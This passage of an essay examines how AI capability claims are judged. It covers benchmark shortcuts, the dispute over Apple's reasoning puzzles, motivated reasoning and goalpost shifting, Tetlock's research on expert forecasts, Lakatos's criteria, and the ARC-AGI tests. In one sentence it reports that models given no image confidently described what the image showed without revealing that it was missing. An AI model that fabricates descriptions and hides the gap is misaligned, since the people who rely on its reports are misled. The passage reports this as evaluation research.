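In another experiment, on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues left the text alone and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. This is the same idea as reversing the claim. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. They saw this as a sign that the models relied on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledged that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

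But GPT-5 did much better than BERT had. If it had ignored the images, it would have kept giving the old answers and scored at most about 17%. Instead it chose the newly correct answer about half the time. GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on the real ability and partly on shortcuts, and its original score of 83% didn't show how much each contributed.

Asadi and colleagues found a similar mixture across six widely used tests. Four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their scores when the researchers removed the images. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On a five-option microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 71% of its score. Random guessing would have scored about 20%, which is about a third of its score with images.

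They also deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of each test. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, worse than guessing. The deletion had probably left questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, so a model that gave the text any weight would do badly. Asadi and colleagues therefore say the new scores are useful only for comparing those three models with one another.

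How researchers remove the information also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they simply left the image out. Test designers often ask models to guess in this way when screening for bad questions, so they probably miss some. *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, a Polish test of image understanding from August 2026, simply leaves the image out, and also includes a version with the image but no question.

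### When a guess takes real knowledge

A model that scores well with information missing may be reasoning rather than using a trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 still got 56% on a set of grade-school science questions, far above chance. The researchers then read some models' written reasoning. Sometimes the model had used a trick, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but often it had tried to work out what the question must have been. When it tried this, its reconstruction matched the real question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly.

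Inferring a science question from its answer choices takes some knowledge of science, which the test was meant to measure. But Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the questions before. Written reasoning is also weak evidence of how a model reached an answer. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, models that were given no image confidently described what it showed, and nothing in their descriptions revealed that the image was missing.

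Changing a test item lets researchers check for a shortcut without having to trust the model's explanation. One question was about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question deleted, Gemini still picked the correct answer, the car engine, and its explanation was that the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the bottle. For the same reason, Niven and Kao's reversed claims are better evidence than the 71% BERT scored on warrants alone.

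### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Evidence that a system is narrow can be faulty too. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple mainly studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. They used four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, a checkers puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

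On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers supplied the solution procedure for two of the puzzles, but it didn't help. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where it failed a version that takes just eleven. The researchers thought large River Crossing puzzles might be rare on the web, in which case the models' success depended on what they had seen in training. They concluded that the models' reasoning didn't generalize beyond a certain complexity.

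The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They later dropped these cases, calling them "less suitable" for testing planning, but replied that models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution exists.

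Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room to write the moves. An early draft put the limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. The corrected figure was 12 or 13, well past the point of failure, but Lawsen kept the conclusion and argued instead that the models had chosen to stop early. Lawsen later said the paper was a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder, but by then many people had taken it seriously.

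A better version of the objection is that a model is likely to make a mistake somewhere in any long list. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 in a row without a mistake. But a steady error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40. At that rate, a model would finish the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

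Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials nearly all the programs worked. This shows that the models could produce the right procedure, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because the procedure is standard and almost certainly appears in their training data.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both complaints on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to rule out answer length as the problem, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

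The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat held four. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without breaking the rule. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. So Apple's Tower of Hanoi result held up fairly well, at least for this model, but a large part of its River Crossing result did not.

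### The same standard for people and machines

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of AI capabilities, welcomed Apple's results. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he says The Guardian ran a version of his comments under a headline about AIs that fail at "puzzles a child can do". A child can solve a small Tower of Hanoi, but probably few adults could recite 255 moves without a mistake. Marcus answers in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have that excuse. But those gigabytes mostly store what the model learned in training. To know where the disks are now, the model has to work through the moves it has already written.

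In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner defines "anthropofabulation" as scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, for example, that someone might demand nearly perfect grammar from a language model before crediting it with knowing the rules, while ignoring the slips that people make.

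People usually excuse human slips by distinguishing a person's underlying ability (competence) from what they do on a given occasion (performance). A nervous student may know more than an exam shows, and a student who cheats may know less. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines to tell superficial failures from deep ones. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply it to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily doubting that a success shows competence but rarely doubting that a failure shows a lack of it.

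One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

An enthusiast could misuse this argument, because every test has some feature that can be blamed for a failure. The remedy is to remove that feature and test again. Adding worked examples did this for grammar, and the models recovered. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did it for answer length, and Gemini still failed.

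Whether a system should be allowed to use tools in a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, asked why anyone should judge a language model without tools when ordinary chatbots can run code, The Decoder reports. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Chan is right if the question is what AI systems can do in the world, including what damage they could do. Apple's rule against tools makes sense if the question is whether the model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but then people should also have to do it without pencil and paper.

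Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine that solves a problem differently from people can't really have the ability. In their example, a machine that adds by looking up memorized sums in a giant table takes a narrow route, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. A machine that uses a general procedure for addition doesn't, even if no person has ever added that way. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue's play was narrow because its method was of no use outside chess, not because it searched millions of positions, which people don't do.

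A single system can also contain both kinds of method. Millière and Rathkopf describe small neural networks, trained on a form of addition, that had developed a general procedure while memorized answers still interfered with it. The networks did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorized answers. Someone who tested them before then would have found real evidence of memorization and could easily have missed the general procedure.

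## How people change criteria to protect a conclusion

A researcher can misjudge how a system passed a test because the evidence is mixed. People can also settle on an explanation because they want it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning doesn't require lying, and often every statement the person makes is true.

Suppose a capability skeptic has said for years that only a general intelligence could write a good short story, and then a magazine accepts one written by a machine. The skeptic could judge the story by whether editors want it, whether readers enjoy it, whether its author has lived through anything, or whether the same author could manage a novel. All of these criteria seemed reasonable beforehand, and nobody had ranked them. The skeptic now notices that the machine has no experience of life, feels that this is what mattered all along, and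 looks no further. If the magazine had rejected the story, the skeptic would have accepted that as enough evidence that the machine had failed, and lived experience would probably never have come up.

The bias affects which standard a skeptic thinks of and when they stop looking for another. It is hard for skeptics to notice in themselves, because they can recheck the argument and find no bad step. An enthusiast can protect a conclusion the same way after an AI fails a test, by deciding that the test was always silly.

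### The hiring experiments

To show that a preference changes people's criteria, researchers need to vary the preference and hold everything else fixed. Uhlmann and Cohen did this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) by asking participants to evaluate a candidate for police chief, who was either a man or a woman and either streetwise or well educated. Participants thought the man and the woman had the same strengths and weaknesses, but they favored the man by rating whichever qualification he had as more important for the job. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, a similar shift favored the woman.

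In a further experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared among them. This suggests that shifting the criteria helped produce the decision and wasn't just an excuse added afterwards.

The two sides in a dispute about AI usually agree on what the machine did, just as the participants agreed on what was in the files, but they disagree about how much it matters.

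Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found the same habit in six studies of hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them appear unbiased to others and to themselves. They did this whether the study gave them a motive to favor their own group or another group, so the habit isn't limited to prejudice. Someone who wants to admit a disadvantaged applicant can also play down the importance of grades.

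These experiments are two decades old, and this kind of research has a poor record. *Creative destruction in science* starts from the premise that many published findings, perhaps most, don't readily replicate. When researchers reran a well-known hiring experiment on science professors with larger samples, they found small preferences for women, where the original had found a preference for men. These problems should make us less sure how much people's preferences change their criteria, or how often this happens outside a psychology study. They don't refute the claim that it happens, because that claim doesn't depend on which candidate people prefer.

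### What people call human after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the most direct experiments on AI. They became interested when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's top players. People who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive to them, and the conversation would turn to what AI couldn't yet do. According to Simmons (2023) in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, the pair listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20 attributes, but by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the distinctive ones.

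In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees. They then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, the researchers only told people that AI was improving, and got the same result. The researchers tested nearly 5,000 people across four experiments, according to their own account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

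Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would mark down the attributes that AI shares, but people who read about AI still rated logic as just as essential to being human. The researchers named their finding "the AI effect", though that term usually also covers demoting what AI can do, as Hofstadter did with chess while promoting music. These participants promoted love without demoting anything.

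The result is also about being human rather than being intelligent. Someone can think that a creature without love isn't human and still call it intelligent, so rating love higher doesn't by itself protect any belief about machine intelligence. The comparison between the two articles doesn't show that people felt threatened either, because an article about clever machines may just remind people of what machines lack.

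Later studies have looked at art, where the criteria are looser. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people in Reddit art forums and critics writing for Artnet put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. Other changes in the art world over the same period might explain this shift, but the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment. People who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture then judged a human-made sculpture more by criteria that AI doesn't meet than did people who had seen only human work.

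*Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when its label credited an AI, and that the drop was larger among those who believed only humans can be creative. The researchers interpreted this as people defending a shaken worldview, but participants could also have been applying their beliefs consistently. Someone who sincerely believes that machines can't create anything would consider a picture less creative after learning that a machine made it, even if nothing had ever threatened that belief.

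Manav Raj and colleagues kept finding the penalty for creative writing in many studies over about two years, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Readers thought the machine's text was less authentic. Authenticity may be a good thing to want from a poem, but it depends on the poem's origin and doesn't measure the ability of whatever wrote it.

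Some studies find that people don't defend human uniqueness. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung summarizes an experiment in which exposure to ChatGPT led people to doubt that the human mind is unique, including in its capacity to feel. PsyPost describes research in which seeing an emotional, dancing robot led participants to view people as less human if the robot's abilities were about as good as a person's, but as more human if it also had superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. People's reactions to a capable machine therefore seem to depend on the machine and on what researchers ask, so a critic can't assume that any given person is reacting defensively.

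The AI effect can occur without defensiveness because, as Turing pointed out, people see less intelligence in what they can explain. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) connects this point to his choice of judges. He wanted average people who were not "expert about machines", and was prepared for experts to explain away whatever a machine did. The paper treats the AI effect as the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, in which people readily imagine intelligence in a computer. Experts may therefore underestimate a machine's intelligence, while novices may overestimate it.

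### How experts defend a failed forecast

Most people who argue about AI milestones in public are experts with predictions on record, so evidence about experts is more useful than evidence about students. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in a 2005 book. His experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, as Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance.

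*Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, lists the defenses experts used when events contradicted their forecasts. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Defense | How it might sound in a dispute about AI | What would make it a fair point |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I meant a system that passed without training for the test." | The forecast included that condition when it was made |
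| Something unexpected interfered | "AI would have replaced most translators if the courts hadn't stepped in." | The change was on schedule until the ruling |
| It nearly happened | "One engineer happened to notice, or we'd have had a disaster." | Records of the incident show how close it came |
| Right, but early | "General intelligence is coming, only five years later." | The forecaster gives a new date and says what would count as missing it |
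| Nobody could have known | "AI is impossible to predict." | The forecaster is equally modest about the forecasts that came true |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to worry about a harmless model than miss a dangerous one." | The forecaster had called it a precaution, not a likely outcome |
| Bad luck | "I gave it a 10% chance, and it happened." | About one in ten of the forecaster's 10% events happen |

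Only the first of these defenses changes what a milestone was said to show, so only it can be goalpost shifting in the strict sense. The others excuse the forecast without changing what the milestone means. They still matter because a person who loses one defense can move to another, and critics tend to call the whole retreat goalpost shifting.

Any of the seven defenses can be true. Governments do fall by a handful of votes, for example. But experts use these defenses selectively. By the same logic, a forecaster whose prediction came true by a handful of votes should say that it nearly failed, and hardly anyone does. Tetlock's experts were also reluctant to let their rivals use the near-miss defense.

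He tested how much the excuses mattered by giving partial credit for near misses. The experts who relied on such excuses gained the most, since they had more misses to excuse. But they caught up with the better forecasters only when he made the credit implausibly large.

Faulty memory makes this worse. After the events they had forecast, experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate. When someone is accused of goalpost shifting, they may therefore sincerely forget having said that chess needed general intelligence, while their accuser may sincerely remember a bolder claim than anyone made.

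### How far they changed their minds

Tetlock placed his experts on a scale between two types, hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and are more willing to change their minds. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes more likely to say "however". The foxes forecast better. How experts thought mattered much more than whether they were on the left or the right, although moderates did better than extremists.

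To measure updating, Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much the outcome should change their confidence. When they were wrong, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by only 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident. When they were right, LeCompte reports, foxes changed theirs by 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 80%.

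The foxes updated their beliefs too cautiously, but about equally so after success and failure. The hedgehogs updated a lot after success and little after failure, which breaks the rule that people shouldn't expect a test to shift their beliefs in one direction on average.

We can apply these percentages to the skeptic from the earlier example, who gives a probability of 0.01 that a system is general and should move to 0.08 if it passes a test. A skeptic who updates like a hedgehog moves only to 0.023 after a pass, but makes most of the warranted update after a failure. Averaged over both results, weighted by the skeptic's own odds of each, one test lowers the probability from 0.01 to about 0.005. The skeptic can therefore expect testing alone to strengthen their doubt. An enthusiast with the opposite habit who starts at 0.5 can expect to rise to about 0.62. Tetlock's experts weren't forecasting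 AI, so these numbers only illustrate how much the habit could distort someone's beliefs.

The habit is hard to spot because a skeptic's stated opinion is nearly the same with or without it. A skeptic who investigates the pass and confirms that a narrow route exists should end up at 0.018, while one who investigates nothing and doesn't update ends up at 0.023.

All of Tetlock's experts set a higher standard of proof for data that contradicted them. Foxes admitted this with some embarrassment, while hedgehogs defended it by arguing that a challenge to established knowledge ought to get special scrutiny. The hedgehogs are partly right. If someone has good reason to think a result very unlikely, a mistake in the experiment is often the better explanation for it. But setting a high standard is only honest if strong evidence can meet it, and Tetlock found that hedgehogs responded less than foxes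 did to the quality of the data against them.

People who change their minds easily aren't necessarily accurate either. When Tetlock had experts imagine detailed scenarios, the scenarios came to seem more likely to them, and foxes were more susceptible to this than hedgehogs. Some assigned competing outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. A fox who reads a vivid story about AI catastrophe or abundance may change their forecast more than the story justifies.

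### Who has a motive

Everyone in these disputes has something to protect, although critics most often look for motives in capability skeptics, because skeptics are the ones explaining away a success. An enthusiast may own shares in an AI company or work for one. A person who warns of catastrophe may have chosen a career because of that belief, and may depend on donors who share it. A risk skeptic may sell a product that regulation would delay. Anyone who has made a public prediction will look better if it comes true.

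Media attention also gives experts a motive to overstate what a milestone shows, largely regardless of which side they are on. Tetlock found that more overconfident forecasters were more prominent in the media, and that journalists tended to seek out decisive "hedgehogs" over "foxes" who kept qualifying their views. An expert who says a milestone proves everything, or nothing, is more likely to get a call from a reporter than one who says it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.08.

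One person can also have conflicting motives. A researcher at an AI company has a financial reason to think its model is very capable and another to think it is harmless. Someone who expects a catastrophe would presumably be delighted to be wrong, but might also be embarrassed. A determined critic can therefore find a motive behind almost any opinion, including a correct one, so finding one provides very little evidence about whether the opinion is true.

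### Why a motivated person may still be right

In the police chief experiment, the researchers could call the shift a bias without knowing what makes a good police chief. An applicant's gender is not evidence about whether the job needs schooling, so it shouldn't have affected people's answers to that question. The researchers could also compare people who had seen a man's file with people who had seen a woman's.

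An AI milestone has neither of the experiments' advantages. The machine's success threatens the skeptic's belief, but it is also evidence about the task, sometimes good evidence that the task was easier than it looked. We also can't observe what Hofstadter would have said chess requires if Deep Blue had lost every game in 1996. The experiments show that people in general change their criteria to protect a conclusion, but they can't show that Hofstadter did, let alone that he was wrong. He may well have wanted chess to matter less than music, but it is still true that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?"

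A person's motive affects how far we should take their word. Suppose we think a narrow route is as likely to exist as not, and a committed skeptic announces that there must be one. If the skeptic would say so 95% of the time when a narrow route exists and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement should raise our probability only from 0.5 to 0.54. The same announcement from a disinterested expert, who would make it 80% of the time when the route exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, should raise it to 0.89.

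That discount applies to bare opinions and mostly disappears once the skeptic produces something other people can check. Niven and Kao's suspicion of BERT's score was a kind of motive, since it made them look for a flaw where a researcher pleased with the score might have stopped. But an enthusiast can test BERT on their reversed claims and get the same result.

Researchers' motives can still distort this kind of evidence by affecting which results they leave out. If a critic rewords a test in twenty ways and publishes only the version that makes the model fail, the result is true but misleading. An enthusiast can mislead readers in the same way by publishing only the one prompt that works. Knowing the motive is useful here because it gives readers a reason to ask for the unpublished results.

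## Tests for telling the two kinds of revision apart

We usually can't observe why someone changed their mind about a milestone, but we can examine what their new position commits them to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging scientists in roughly this way. He noticed that scientists rarely drop a theory the first time an observation contradicts it. They change something else to make the observation fit, and since they are often right to do so, he wanted a way to tell the good changes from the bad ones.

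### Lakatos on rescuing a theory

In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. In the usual telling, the astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe instead dealt with awkward observations by adding epicycles, small circles that a planet supposedly traced while it travelled around a larger one. The extra circles accounted for positions already on record but did not help astronomers work out where to find anything new.

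Lakatos applied this contrast to research programmes, meaning series of theories built around one core idea. A programme is progressive if the changes people make to save it also lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true. It is degenerating if the changes only account for the results that prompted them.

A legitimate revision can still be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculation Galle had used to find Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Proposing Vulcan was about as reasonable as proposing Neptune, because astronomers could check both proposals with telescopes. Lakatos also set no deadline for judging a programme. A programme can degenerate for years and then recover, so its defenders can always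 ask for more time. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that this left the standard with no force.

Lakatos had an earlier idea that fits disputes about words like "intelligence" even better. His *Proofs and Refutations* discusses a formula for polyhedra, or solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, one pupil replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a true polyhedron, and redefines the word to exclude it. When someone finds another counterexample, the pupil redefines the word again. Lakatos called this "monster-barring", and the pupil can use it to protect the formula from every counterexample without learning anything about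 solids.

He thought a redefinition was fruitful if it came from studying why the counterexample worked. The classic proof of the formula begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if it were rubber. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way because its inner and outer surfaces are separate. A mathematician can therefore limit the formula to solids that can be flattened, which explains why the hollow cube breaks it and identifies other solids that may break it too. A solid shaped like a picture frame can't be flattened either, and its total is 0. Such counterexamples later led mathematicians to a better theorem, which describes how the total depends on the number of holes through a solid.

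Someone who responds to Deep Blue by saying that chess never involved real thinking is redefining thinking to exclude a counterexample, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A legitimate revision can draw on how the program works and say that search does well in games with fixed rules, a manageable number of moves, and positions that a simple formula can score. That account predicts which other games the same method should win. Go has many more legal moves and no simple way to score a position, and programs took almost two decades longer to beat the best players, using a different method.

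### False summits

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by the teacher of a graduate seminar, applies Lakatos's distinction to AI. It compares a passed milestone to a false summit, a point on a climb that looks like the top until you reach it. The idea came from a class about friendship with chatbots. One student, who had made friends online purely through text, realized they had always assumed that they and a friend would meet if either travelled near the other. The student hadn't noticed that this mattered until the class compared these friends with chatbots, which can't meet anyone in person.

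The student would have felt hurt if an online friend had visited a nearby town without getting in touch, and that reaction has nothing to do with AI. This suggests that the student didn't invent the requirement to exclude chatbots, as critics could reasonably suspect. If people held a criterion before they stated it, there is usually evidence of it in how they treated older cases. Such evidence is harder to find for Hofstadter's complaint that chess lacks the emotional depth of music, since few people before 1996 would have said that a grandmaster wasn't really thinking.

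According to the essay, an honest reviser will offer a positive account of the ability, with new ways of measuring it and new predictions, while a goalpost shifter will only find reasons to deny that the latest success counts. This is a good start, but building a new test is easier than making a risky prediction. Anyone who knows a system's weak spots can write a test it will fail. A risky prediction can turn out to be wrong, as Le Verrier's would have if Galle had not found Neptune near the predicted position.

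### Six questions to ask about a revision

Lakatos's distinction covers only part of what we need to know, so the table adds questions about timing, evidence and the person's record.

| Question | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person state the new criterion before the pass? | They couldn't have picked it to fit the result | Someone can list so many criteria that one is always left over, or announce that no result will count |
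| Is there evidence of how the system passed? | Other people can check it, whatever the person's motive | The evidence may come from an older system or one odd version of the test |
| Does the revision predict something new that could turn out false? | Almost any story can explain a result that is already in | The prediction may be too safe, such as "it will still make mistakes" |
| Would the person have counted a failure as evidence? | If so, they have to count the pass in the other direction | Some tests are fairly lopsided, so that failing shows a lot and passing shows only a little |
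| Does the person admit the earlier error and trust similar milestones less? | Someone who misjudged one task has probably misjudged others like it | Admitting an error costs little, and a person who made no error has none to admit |
| Would any result end the revising? | Otherwise no evidence could ever change the conclusion | The result may be impossible to reach, or to recognize |

The question about timing has experimental support, since committing to criteria in advance removed the bias in the police chief study. But requiring advance commitment would be too strict, because people learn things from a pass that they couldn't have known before. A person who states a new criterion late can make up for it with a prediction, so the question about predictions probably deserves the most weight.

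The same questions work for an enthusiast who explains away a failure, with "pass" and "failure" swapped.

The tests work better on single claims than on people. Hofstadter's decision to give chess less weight does well on most of them. His decision in the same month to give music and literature more weight does badly, because he made no new prediction and didn't say what would change his mind.

### What Chollet said before anyone passed

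ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests whose makers have repeatedly written down what they expected before the results came in. It goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks are from anything it had practised.

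Chollet also replied to people who complain about the AI effect. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a program may play well only because its programmers were intelligent. He concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. This reply applies to chess and Go, and he published it before language models became famous. But he designed his own test to be one of the exceptions, so the reply leaves him more open to the charge of goalpost shifting if he discounts a program that passes it.

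Each puzzle in the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help much.

Chollet suggested in the same paper that a machine able to solve these puzzles as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this speculative and compared it to earlier hopes about chess that had failed. He thought it could prove wrong, particularly if the puzzles had unintelligent shortcuts. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that beating the test wouldn't necessarily mean progress towards general intelligence if the method went against the test's spirit.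 So he had offered ARC-AGI-1 as evidence, with an exception for narrow methods, before any system came close to passing it.

Scores rose only from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite the far larger effort behind GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). This supported Chollet's view that simply training bigger models on more text wouldn't be enough. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

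Chollet could easily have used his exception, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. He mentioned this but still called the result "surprising and important" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He also said that o3 wasn't AGI, since it failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3%. His prediction was safer than the prediction of Neptune, because he had some early results and was helping to design the new puzzles, but he could have been wrong.

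His suggestion from 2019 did worse. By the end of 2024 a machine had solved most of ARC-AGI-1, but it plainly could not learn most human work from a few demonstrations. Either the suggestion was false or the test could be solved with shortcuts. Both possibilities should have made Chollet and his colleagues more cautious about what the next test would show, and they were.

### The second and third versions

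ARC Prize, the organization Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has released two successors and is working on a third.

| Version | Released | What it asks for | Time until a model got close to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a new rule from a few examples | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Interpret symbols, combine several rules, and decide when each applies | About a year |
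| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Explore a game with no instructions, work out its goal, and plan | Just over five months |
| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | Come up with new ideas | |

*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the benchmark, says its larger set of tasks should give a more detailed picture of abstract reasoning at higher levels of difficulty. The benchmark's makers tested the puzzles on people to check that humans could solve them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. That report also describes signs that companies' models had encountered ARC puzzles in training. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the colors that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

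A year later, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model separately write and test programs that might turn the first grid into the second. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is much closer to working out a rule than to remembering an answer. But Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69%, which beats the 2025 winner. It would be odd to call such a network generally intelligent, so at least a third of the test seems solvable by narrow methods.

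ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still low, so it can't have chosen the new criteria in response to a pass on the earlier test. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the system sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that nobody tells the system what the squares represent or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the system needs on each level compared with people who are also new to the game.

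Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Between those dates, ARC Prize changed the scoring. It had been comparing machines with the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, so ARC Prize switched to a comparison with more typical human play. This moved the goalposts in the machines' favor when no machine was close to reaching them.

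### OpenAI's complaint about the test

The revision that deserved the most suspicion came from OpenAI, an AI enthusiast. In July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and the company objected to the harness, the software that connected the model to the benchmark's games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning and another that compressed long histories.

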